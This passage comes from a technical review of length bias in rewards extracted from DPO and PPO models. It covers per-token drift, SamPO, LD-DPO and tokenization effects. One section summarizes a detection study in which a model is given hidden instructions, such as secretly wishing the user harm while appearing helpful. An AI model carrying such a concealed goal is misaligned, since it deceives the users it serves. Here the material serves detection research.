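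Oi and colleagues tested two ways of dividing responses into units for feedback. Windows with a fixed number of tokens give longer responses more units, while a fixed number of units per response gives longer responses larger units. Suppose a preferred response has 600 tokens, a rejected one has 400, and every token's term falls by $c$. With four units per response, each comparison is between 150 preferred tokens and 100 rejected ones, so its margin changes by $-50c$. With fixed windows, the shift cancels over the first 400 tokens, and the last 200 tokens of the preferred response are compared only with padding. If the padding contributes nothing, the margins change by a total of $-200c$ with either method, as in DPO.

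## How strongly extracted rewards track response length

The same trained model can show a strong length effect on one set of responses and almost none on another. A measurement is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whose text the researchers scored, which reference model they used, and whether the training objective included a KL penalty. Without that penalty, the log-ratio might not correspond to the reward.

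### DPO on short dialogues and summaries

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) published an early study of length exploitation in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two public sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. They began each run with supervised fine-tuning and used the fine-tuned model as the reference model. The DPO loss is derived from the KL-penalized objective, so β times the log-ratio is the right quantity to extract here, subject to errors from imperfect training.

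Annotators preferred slightly longer responses in both datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred, mean tokens (median) | Rejected, mean tokens (median) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) | 74.0 and 73.3 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) | 13.9 and 13.4 |

The preferred responses were about 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH and 8% longer in TL;DR. The DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the annotators had seen. Park and colleagues trained with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and smaller values gave longer responses on average. The doubling did not occur when they trained Phi-2, a model of similar size, on UltraFeedback. Its responses were only 9% longer than those of its reference model.

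A regression of the extracted reward on response length found little or no relationship for the preferred and rejected responses in the datasets. On the DPO models' own responses, length explained 30–46% of the variance, or a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. These figures are for β = 0.1 and include models trained with an added length penalty. The other values of β gave a similar pattern.

A percentage of variance does not measure how many nats each extra token adds. The regression also appears to pool responses to different prompts, since the evaluation used 256 prompts and 256 sampled answers. Each prompt has its own constant $Z(x)$, which can create a length trend even in an optimal policy. In the question-answering example from the previous section, the reference model is right half the time and correct answers have a log-ratio of 0.69. If it were right only 1% of the time, their log-ratio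 would be 4.60. Harder questions often need longer answers, so a regression across questions would show the extracted reward rising with length, even though length has no effect within any one question.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a study of what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes the coefficients in a regression of reward on features such as length, but not the optimal policy. The coefficients also depend on the text used to estimate them, so the same reward function can have different length slopes on dataset responses and on model responses.

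Some correlation on the policy's own text follows almost automatically once its responses have become longer. Write $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response. For responses to one prompt, with both models assigning positive probability to the same texts,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},\ |y|\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}|y|-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|y|$$

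This is because weighting responses from the policy by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ turns an average under the policy into an average under the reference model. If the policy writes longer responses than the reference model, the right-hand side is negative. The inverted ratio then tends to fall with length, so the log-ratio usually rises. This isn't guaranteed, because a few responses with very low log-ratios can dominate the covariance. Still, the direction of the correlation that Park and colleagues found on model responses adds little to the fact that those responses were longer.

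### Two explanations for the contrast

Park and colleagues attribute the contrast to extrapolation. DPO trains only on the responses in the dataset, which provide little information about how to score much longer ones. The extracted reward could then depend little on length within the range of the data but increase with length beyond it. They add that the DPO policy is optimal for its own extracted reward, so the reward must drive any exploitation. That argument can't identify a cause, because every policy is optimal for its own extracted reward, whatever made its responses long.

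The sign argument from the previous section implies a similar contrast without any extrapolation. Per-token terms average at least zero on text from the policy and at most zero on text from the reference model. Fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset makes it write more like the dataset, so totals should tend to rise with length on the policy's responses and stay flat or fall on dataset responses.

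The comparison that Park and colleagues made changes the author and the length at the same time. Separating the two would require scoring text from both authors at both lengths:

| Text scored | If extrapolation explains the contrast | If the sign argument explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's responses, lengths typical of the data | Little or no trend | Rising |
| Policy's responses, much longer | Rising | Rising |
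| Reference model's responses, lengths typical of the data | Little or no trend | Flat or falling |
| Reference model's responses, much longer | Rising | Flat or falling |

The first and last rows would settle the question. The test should use several responses per prompt and examine the average term at each position as well as the totals. The totals alone could mislead, because sorting complete responses by length can itself create a trend. If extrapolation is responsible, the average term should become more positive at positions beyond the usual length of the training responses.

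The simplest version of the sign argument assumes that dataset text behaves exactly like text from the reference model. The near-absence of a trend on dataset responses is mild evidence against it. Other models do show a large negative average on dataset text. For Mistral, Im and colleagues measured −0.30 nats per token. If that drift applied uniformly to responses whose lengths varied as much as those in HH, length would explain about 85% of the variance in the log-ratio, assuming independent noise of the size they measured and no other differences between responses. Park and colleagues found nothing close to this on their datasets, so the slope on dataset text evidently depends on the model, the data or the training settings.

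Reward can correlate weakly with length on short responses even when the drift per token is substantial. Suppose each token in a TL;DR summary has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the drift is 0.1 nats per token. If the summaries average 37 tokens with a standard deviation of 14, length explains only about 5% of the variance in reward. If the policy's summaries average 75 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, a spread chosen for illustration, the same drift explains about 18%. Part of the difference in correlation could therefore come from the wider range of lengths, even if the slope is the same for both kinds of text.

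Park and colleagues also compared average length with the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio on the policy's own responses. They found only a weak relationship, whereas a constant per-token drift shared by all their models would make the two rise together. Length-penalized models trained at β = 0.05 wrote responses about as long as those of models trained at β = 0.5, but moved further from the reference model. Each token's contribution to the log-ratio therefore differs between training runs, so a length correction estimated on one model may not suit another.

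### Measurements on preference pairs

Most uses of an extracted reward compare two responses to one prompt, which removes the prompt constant. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this comparison for DPO and OTPO, a variant that gives tokens different weights. With DPO, the difference in extracted reward stayed close to 0.1 regardless of the difference in length. This agrees with the weak relationship that Park and colleagues found on dataset responses. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means the higher-reward response has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred, so this DPO model barely separated the responses and left little variation for length to explain.

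With OTPO, the differences ranged from −0.4 to 1.0, and the largest ones occurred between responses of similar length. The paper interprets this as a sign that content drives the reward. Another explanation may be that most pairs have similar lengths, which would give extreme values more chances to appear there. The paper also compares length with the log-probability of a response, but this is less informative about extracted rewards. A log-probability is a sum of terms that are never positive, so it depends on length in any language model, whereas the log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

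Another way to study length is to score only the beginning of each response, as *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) does with DPO models on pairs from the public preference dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. The extracted reward agreed closely with the annotators' choices even when it covered only the opening, and agreement improved as the reward covered more of the response. If both openings have the same number of tokens, a uniform per-token drift cancels, so agreement on those openings cannot come from a reward for total length.

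The improvement from later tokens is harder to interpret. These tokens may contain real information about quality, such as an error in the last paragraph. But if annotators in this dataset tended to choose longer responses, a reward that simply grew with length would also agree with them more often as the cut moved towards the end. Comparing pairs where the preferred response is shorter with pairs where it is longer would help distinguish these explanations.

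### A reasoning model trained without a KL penalty

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before giving an answer, so even a small drift could determine which solution scores highest. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LaSeR* on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model produced by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. They sampled 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and plotted the running total of the log-ratio over each solution. In all 32, the total rose as the number of tokens grew, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. The researchers conclude that the extracted reward is not a reliable way to choose between solutions, because wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones.

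The design is cleaner than a regression across prompts because all solutions answer the same problem, and so share one constant, and because the denominator is the model from which reinforcement learning started. The evidence is still thin, because it covers a single problem and includes no correlation coefficient. The equal-reward test also requires separate trends for correct and wrong solutions. The plot colours the two groups differently, but Yang and colleagues do not report a trend for each. The model solves 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems on average in their evaluation. At that rate, about five of 32 attempts would be correct, too few to estimate a trend reliably.

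The model wrote these solutions itself, so by the sign argument the running total would rise on average even for an optimal policy. Any evidence of a length effect therefore has to come from the final totals, not the rising curves.

A more basic problem is that the extraction formula doesn't fit how this model was trained. The formula that Yang and colleagues use to motivate the extracted reward assumes a KL penalty with a positive weight β. The developers' report, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), describes training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rule-based rewards "without any KL regularization". With β at zero, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so two optimal policies can have opposite length trends in their log-ratios if one favours long correct solutions and the other short ones. The measurement therefore shows how reinforcement learning changed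 the model's probabilities, but it can't show that an extraction method distorted the reward.

The same problem affects many reasoning models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that trained without a KL penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept one. It also reports that in an experiment by the Open-Reasoner-Zero team, the penalty significantly limited how much responses lengthened. Models trained without it may therefore lengthen their responses more, which by the covariance formula above would tend to strengthen the length trend on their own text. Yang and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to zero in their training runs.

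They also claim more broadly that the absolute value of the extracted reward grows in proportion to response length, because it is a sum over tokens. This is false for the optimal policy when the reward depends only on correctness, because the sum telescopes to a total that doesn't depend on length. Qwen2.5-7B-Base solves 3.5% of AIME 2024 problems in their evaluation. For a problem that a reference model solves at this rate, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives every correct solution a log-ratio of about 3.35 nats and every wrong one about −6.65, whatever their length. This policy would answer correctly about 99.9% of the time.

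Away from the optimum, the total should grow in proportion to length when drift outweighs both random error and the reward. Plotting final totals against length on logarithmic axes, separately for correct and wrong solutions, would show whether drift dominates in this way for a given model.

*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, similarly states that when DPO uses the summed reward, the margin between two responses grows with the number of tokens. The developers therefore trained on the mean log-ratio per token, with β = 5, so one nat of total log-ratio adds 0.05 to the reward of a 100-token response but only 0.01 to that of a 500-token response. Because the loss compares these means, the usual sum would be the wrong reward to extract from this model. Someone who downloads a model without knowing its training loss could find a length effect merely by applying the wrong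 formula.

### A likelihood ratio that barely depends on length

Results based on sums over tokens don't always depend strongly on length. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct hidden instructions, such as to love owls or to secretly wish the user harm while behaving helpfully. The model answered everyday moral dilemmas or continued sequences of numbers, and filters removed text answers that gave the instruction away. To identify the instruction, Amram computed the probability of each answer under the base model after each of two descriptions of the assistant, and took the logarithm of the ratio.

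This score is also a sum with one term per token, but it isn't an extracted reward. The same base model supplies both probabilities in the ratio, and only the description placed before the answer changes, so the score contains none of the drift that training can cause.

Amram measures success by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one source scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. To check for an effect of length, Amram used regression to remove the part of each score that length could predict and then computed the AUC again:

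| Sources compared | One answer: original → adjusted | Sum over 30 answers: original → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Owl-loving and no hidden instruction, text | 0.88 → 0.81 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Owl-loving and train-loving, text | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Secretly harmful and no hidden instruction, text | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Owl-loving and eagle-loving, numbers | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.89 |

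Except in the first comparison, removing length changed the AUC by at most 0.01 for single answers and 0.05 for sums over 30 answers. In the last row, removing length slightly improved the result, which can happen when length mainly adds noise.

The scores may still have depended on length despite these small changes, since Amram notes that the log-likelihood ratio scales with answer length. When both sources write answers of similar length, this effect shifts both sets of scores alike and has little influence on AUC. The text prompts asked for two or three sentences, which kept the answers short and similar in length. In a reasoning task where wrong solutions are usually longer, the same effect could give many of them higher scores than the correct ones.

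Length can be evidence when the aim is to identify the source of a text. If a hidden instruction makes a model write longer answers, for example, length is evidence of that instruction, so Amram keeps it in the main results. With the exact probabilities from two sources, the summed log-likelihood ratio is the most powerful statistic for telling them apart (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Although extra tokens do not make a response better in the same way, it makes sense for this sum to grow with length because each token can add evidence about the source.

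AUC also ignores the size of the scores, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Amram found that the base model's scores usually overstated the evidence by a factor of about three, even where they ranked answers well. A more direct test of extracted rewards would use pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a known difference in quality and a wide range of lengths. Researchers could then measure how often the log-ratio ranks the better response first, separately for pairs where the better response is shorter and pairs where it is longer.

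## Why preference training lengthens responses

Models usually write longer responses after preference training, and an extracted reward is easy to misread if the reason for the added length is unknown. If annotators favoured longer responses, a reward that rises with length reflects their choices. The reward could also rise with length because training adds up per-token terms, or because the policy now writes longer text than anything the annotators compared. These causes can operate together, and most experiments change more than one.

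### Labels that favour length

The simplest argument is that preferred responses are longer on average, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward length. A language model trained with that reward can then easily raise its score by writing more.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this process from labels to outputs by training Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack used upvotes on technical answers instead of annotators' judgments. In RLCD, a language model wrote a better and a worse reply to the same dialogue under different instructions.

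| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

For the last row, they sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. The rest of the gain came from responses moving into buckets of greater length. On WebGPT and Stack, few buckets contained responses from both before and after training, so they repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty. The shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%.

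They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, $1-|n/L-1|$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $L$ a target length. Language model judges compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. Models trained with standard PPO won 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD, while models trained on the length-only reward won 56%, 59% and 64%.

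A preference for length among the judges can't fully explain these wins. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these responses were longer than the length-trained models' responses. They suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its responses with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-trained models' win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

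The length-only model is also a useful test case for reward extraction because its true reward is known. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens and the standard penalty weight of 0.04, the optimal policy's log-ratio rises by $1/(156\times0.04)\approx0.16$ nats per token up to the target. This slope correctly reflects a reward that depends only on length, so a length correction would remove the whole reward signal.

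The small penalty weight partly explains how labels that only slightly favor longer responses can more than double response length. If the longer response had the same advantage in every WebGPT pair, a win rate of 55.7% would correspond to a reward gap of 0.23. Dividing this gap by the penalty weight of 0.04 gives 5.7 nats, so the optimal policy would multiply the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 300. Even an accurate reward model could therefore cause a large increase in length.

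Reward models also seem to exaggerate annotators' preference for longer responses. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two responses' scores in every training pair and found that most gaps stayed near zero. Where the model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer response, even when that was the wrong choice. The model may thus have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs. An extracted reward that faithfully reproduced such a model would still overstate how much annotators cared about length.

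Balancing the data tests the argument more directly. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, whatever the difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened responses from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred these responses to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, however, the correlation fell only to 0.62, and PPO still lengthened responses from 59 tokens to 82. The reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data learned almost nothing and was right on only 52.6% of pairs.

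PPO did not lengthen responses when it used a harmlessness reward model whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. But a weaker correlation between reward and length doesn't guarantee shorter responses. When Singhal and colleagues added RLCD training pairs in which the losing response answered a different prompt, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but the average length after PPO rose from 94 to 112 tokens.

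### Sums with more terms

DPO might also lengthen responses because it scores them by adding up token terms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, base this argument on the gradient of the DPO loss. If $\Delta$ is the extracted reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the gradient is

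$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})\right)$$

A preferred response of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms to the first sum, while a rejected response of 200 tokens contributes 200 to the second. The extra terms also enter $\Delta$. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates a preferred response's reward when it is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when it is shorter, so training favours length.

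Their remedy, SamPO, draws equal numbers of tokens at random from both responses. In this example, it would use all 200 rejected tokens and 200 of the 300 preferred ones. The preference labels stay the same, and any shift common to all tokens cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

To show the imbalance, they split UltraFeedback by length and trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each part. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. The starting model scored 49.69.

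| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Both methods used the same labels, so labels alone cannot explain why only DPO collapsed on the second set. A likely reason is that DPO does not prevent training from shifting the log-probability of every token. If the preferred response is always shorter, lowering every token's probability widens the gap in every pair, and log-probabilities can fall without limit. If the preferred response is always longer, raising every token's probability also widens the gap, but no probability can exceed 1. The experiment is good evidence that unequal token counts matter during training, although benchmark scores do not measure output length.

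The argument that these counts favour longer outputs is weaker. Adding terms increases the sum only if they are positive on average, but Im and colleagues measured negative averages on dataset text. With the drift they found for Mistral, a preferred response 50 tokens longer than its rival would lose 0.45 units of reward, so DPO would underestimate that response's reward.

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ shrinks as the gap grows, so an overestimated reward reduces a pair's weight in training. Lu and colleagues, however, say that such pairs contribute more. With the negative drift above and no other differences, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if its preferred response is 50 tokens longer and 0.39 if it is 50 tokens shorter. The argument that training lengthens responses is therefore stronger when the extra terms are negative.

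Training can also lengthen responses when the reward isn't summed over tokens. PPO uses an explicit reward model that gives each response a single score, yet it produced longer responses than DPO on all three datasets in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. DPO's responses averaged 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

Suppose a policy ends its response at each token with probability $s$. Raising the log-odds of stopping changes the log-probability of an $n$-token response at a rate of $1-ns$. For a preferred response of length $n_w$ and a rejected response of length $n_l$, the difference between these rates is $-s(n_w-n_l)$. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, because all log-ratios are zero. The initial push towards longer responses is therefore proportional to the average of $n_w-n_l$ across pairs. In this simple model, summing log-ratios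 over tokens initially lengthens responses only if the preferred responses are longer on average.

SamPO, which samples equal numbers of tokens from both responses, barely weakens this push toward longer responses. With $s=1/300$, a preferred response of 330 tokens and a rejected one of 270, the difference is −0.20 under DPO and −0.18 on average under SamPO. Each response has only one end token, so a random sample of a given size is less likely to include it when the response is longer.

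### LD-DPO and the size of the length effect

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a length effect in another way. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each whole response and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\bigg/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

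Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5 and the preferred response is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the preferred response is about a million times less probable. One analysis concludes that DPO mainly raises the probability of long preferred responses. When the rejected response is longer, DPO lowers its probability, but according to the same analysis, this does not teach the model to favour the shorter one.

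The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because training changes the model's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the small probability in the denominator cancels. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are $-\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, which are equal in size whatever the lengths of the responses. Length still affects the number of terms in each log-probability, and SamPO addresses this imbalance.

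Probability ratios matter if the reference model is left out. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral 7B model on only the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta = 100$ worked best. At that value, a difference of 0.1 nats gives a pair a weight of almost 0 or almost 1. Training therefore starts with the pairs whose preferred response is less probable than the rejected one, and that response is often the longer of the two. Outputs averaged 744.5 tokens, compared with 205 for the starting model and 359.4 after DPO. DPO removes this initial imbalance by dividing by the reference probabilities.

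LD-DPO, the method that Liu, Bai and colleagues propose, leaves the tokens up to the length of the shorter response unchanged. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer response's remaining tokens by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the method is DPO, and at $\alpha=0$ the extra tokens do not count. They trained six models on UltraFeedback and measured response lengths on AlpacaEval 2, in tokens:

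| Model | Start | DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | Share of DPO's increase removed by SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B Base | 220 | 266 | 259 | 208 | 15% |
| Llama2-13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 484 | 449 | 9% |
| Llama3-8B Base | 167 | 235 | 200 | 144 | 51% |
| Llama3-8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 368 | 308 | 37% |
| Qwen2-7B Base | 173 | 204 | 187 | 155 | 55% |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 399 | 356 | 59% |

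Liu, Bai and colleagues report that LD-DPO shortens responses by 10–40% relative to DPO, though the table gives 8–39%. All six models gave slightly shorter responses after LD-DPO than before it, and their length-controlled win rates were higher than with any other method tested.

For Llama3-8B Instruct, most of the shortening occurred between $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and scores peaked at 0.5. Discounting the extra tokens more heavily than this lowered scores, which suggests that these tokens contain useful information about quality.

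An ablation on the same model fits neither simple explanation. Relative to DPO, discounting the extra tokens only in preferred responses reduced the average length by 41 tokens, and discounting them only in rejected responses reduced it by 42. If the number of terms were the main cause, the second change should have lengthened responses, because it weakens the penalty on long rejected text. The stopping model can explain this shortening, since the discount also weakens the penalty on the rejected response's end token. But for the same reason, it wrongly predicts that discounting only the preferred responses would lengthen outputs.

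The change in response length varies between studies. Lu and colleagues also applied DPO to Llama3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback and $\beta=0.1$, and the average response went from 421 tokens to 422. They attribute the small change to the model's earlier training, which already included RLHF and DPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's responses grew by 67 tokens in the experiment by Liu, Bai and colleagues. The two studies used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs. When Lu and colleagues applied DPO to Tulu2-13B-SFT, the average rose from 262 tokens to 372. With SamPO, it was 339.

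### Text beyond the training data

Responses may also lengthen because of extrapolation, as Park and colleagues proposed. If an extracted reward happens to rise with length beyond the range of lengths in the training pairs, there are no labels there to correct it.

Liu, Liu and Cohan measured which tokens' probabilities change most during DPO. They trained the same Mistral model on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ values between 0.1 and 0.005, and averaged each vocabulary token's log-ratio over validation responses. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, while a few changed drastically, and a smaller $\beta$ increased the share of tokens with large changes. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end token had the largest drop in average log-ratio. As $\beta$ decreased, this drop grew and outputs generally became longer, although the paper does not list their lengths for each $\beta$.

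The DPO loss does little to prevent the end token's probability from falling. Preferred and rejected responses normally both contain an end token, so if the log-probability of each end token falls by 2 nats, the changes cancel in the reward gap, even though the policy has become less likely to stop.

A small fall in the end token's log-probability can make responses much longer. A policy that stops at each token with probability 1/80 writes 80 tokens on average, and halving that probability doubles the average length. The end token's log-probability falls by 0.69 nats, while that of each token that continues the response rises by about 0.006. Over 100 extra tokens, this raises the extracted reward by only 0.06 at $\beta=0.1$. Output length can therefore double while the extracted reward barely depends on length, so the strong correlations that Park and colleagues found on their models' own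 responses must have some further cause.

A failure to stop may also explain one of SamPO's largest successes. After DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues, Lu and colleagues' Pythia 2.8B model wrote 250 tokens on average with a limit of 256, so most responses must have reached the limit or come close to it. With SamPO, the average was 113. But on the TL;DR summaries, SamPO produced longer responses than DPO, at 70 tokens instead of 54.

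However, the fall in the end token is weak evidence for extrapolation to longer text. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured it on validation responses that resemble the training data, so the change occurred within the range the labels cover. The link between a weak KL penalty and longer outputs doesn't distinguish extrapolation from other explanations either. If the labels favour length by a fixed amount per token, each extra token raises the optimal log-ratio by that amount divided by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ lengthens responses in that case too.

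Moving away from the reference model does not always lengthen responses. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further away, but when Lu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with SamPO, responses averaged 424 tokens at $\beta=0.5$, 396 at 0.05 and 317 at 0.01. With PPO, tripling the weight of the penalty for moving away reduced the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but increased it on RLCD from 94 to 97.

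If extrapolation is nevertheless the main cause in a particular model, its extracted reward could still be accurate for responses of the lengths annotators compared, but it would be unreliable for the model's own, longer responses, which are often the ones users want to rank.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Three changes to training would help distinguish the explanations. The table shows how each change should affect response length if the lengthening had only one cause.

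| Change to training | Labels favour length | Sums favour length | Reward extrapolates to longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses in each pair have the same length | Stops | Stops | May continue |
| Shuffled labels | Stops | Continues | May continue |
| Equal token counts, labels unchanged | Continues | Stops | May continue |

Singhal and colleagues came close to running the first test with their balanced datasets, but responses within individual pairs still differed in length, and the policies were trained with PPO on a separate reward model. Responses still grew longer on RLCD, though not on Stack. Repeating the test with DPO would show more about extracted rewards.

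None of the four studies includes shuffled labels among its main experiments. There is a theoretical reason to expect little lengthening from the sum alone. If a coin toss decides which response counts as preferred, the average loss for a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With random labels, the expected loss is smallest at $\Delta=0$, so any dependence of the reward on length raises it. With limited data and several epochs, a model could still memorize the random labels and move away from the reference model. Researchers should therefore compare the model trained on random labels with a normally trained model at the same KL divergence from the reference model. If both models' responses became longer, the labels could not be the reason.

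The third test is SamPO, which both Lu and colleagues and Liu, Bai and colleagues ran. Across the six models in the table of response lengths, equalizing token counts removed between 9% and 59% of the length increase from DPO. Unequal counts seem to account for part of the lengthening, slightly more than half of it in three of the models and less in the other three. The rest could come from the labels or from extrapolation, and SamPO can't separate the two. Running DPO on pairs of exactly equal length could separate them, because it removes the length signal from both the labels and the sums. Any lengthening that remained would have to come from how the policy behaves outside its training data, or from features of the preferred text that happen to lead to longer responses.

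## How tokenization changes a summed or averaged reward

Experiments that equalize the length of two responses usually count tokens, but the amount of text in a token varies. The same answer can have 200 tokens in one model and 260 in another. Even if the reward summed over tokens stays the same, the average per token changes with the token count.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and most current language models use one based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). Developers build its vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. The tokenizer encodes new text by applying these merges in a fixed order of priority, so it always cuts the same text in the same way. The result is called the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually permits many others. *Where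 is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Tokens", which Llama 2's tokenizer cuts into "Tok" and "ens", although there are 52 possible tokenizations in all, including "Tok", "en" and "s".

The word "Tokens" is two tokens long in Llama 2 and has six characters and six bytes. Bytes are the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. A text's character and byte counts are the same for every model.

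### Sums and averages

Suppose a policy is about 20 times as likely as its reference model to write a certain answer, which gives a log-ratio of 3.0 nats. If their tokenizer splits the answer into 10 tokens, the per-token log-ratios add up to 3.0 and average 0.30. If a second policy and reference model assign the same probabilities to every text as the first pair, but their tokenizer splits this answer into 15 tokens, the sum is still 3.0 but the average is 0.20.

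Averaging can even reverse a ranking. Let a second answer to the same prompt have a log-ratio of 3.6:

| | Log-ratio | Tokens, tokenizer 1 | Average | Tokens, tokenizer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3.0 | 10 | 0.300 | 15 | 0.200 |
| Second answer | 3.6 | 15 | 0.240 | 16 | 0.225 |

The first answer has the higher average with tokenizer 1 but the lower average with tokenizer 2. The second answer has the higher sum with both tokenizers.

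EleutherAI, a research group that maintains software for evaluating language models, describes the same problem for multiple-choice tests, where the model's log-probabilities determine its answer. It compares four scores: the total log-probability, the average per token, the average per byte, and the total minus the log-probability of the same answer without the question. The software omits the average per token because two models that assign the same probability to every text can get different scores if their tokenizers differ. Dividing by bytes avoids this. If the answer with a log-ratio of 3.0 has 60 bytes, its average is 0.05 nats per byte with either tokenizer. The fourth score is also a log-ratio, but its denominator is the same model's probability for the answer without the question, instead of a reference model's probability.

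Measuring length in bytes gives a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but whether to divide an extracted reward by length at all depends on what the reward is meant to represent.

### How drift brings the token count back

The sum stays the same in the example because the models assign the same probabilities to whole texts. In a trained model, however, drift can add an error at every token, so a text may accumulate more error if the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

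Token counts vary widely. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Czech and Polish range from 2.2 to 3.7, and Hindi reaches 7.5 with the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For programming languages, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, gives about 4.5 tokens per word. With a drift of 0.01 nats per token, 200 words would accumulate the following errors:

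| Text | Tokens per word | Drift over 200 words (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English, gpt-oss | 1.3 | 2.6 |
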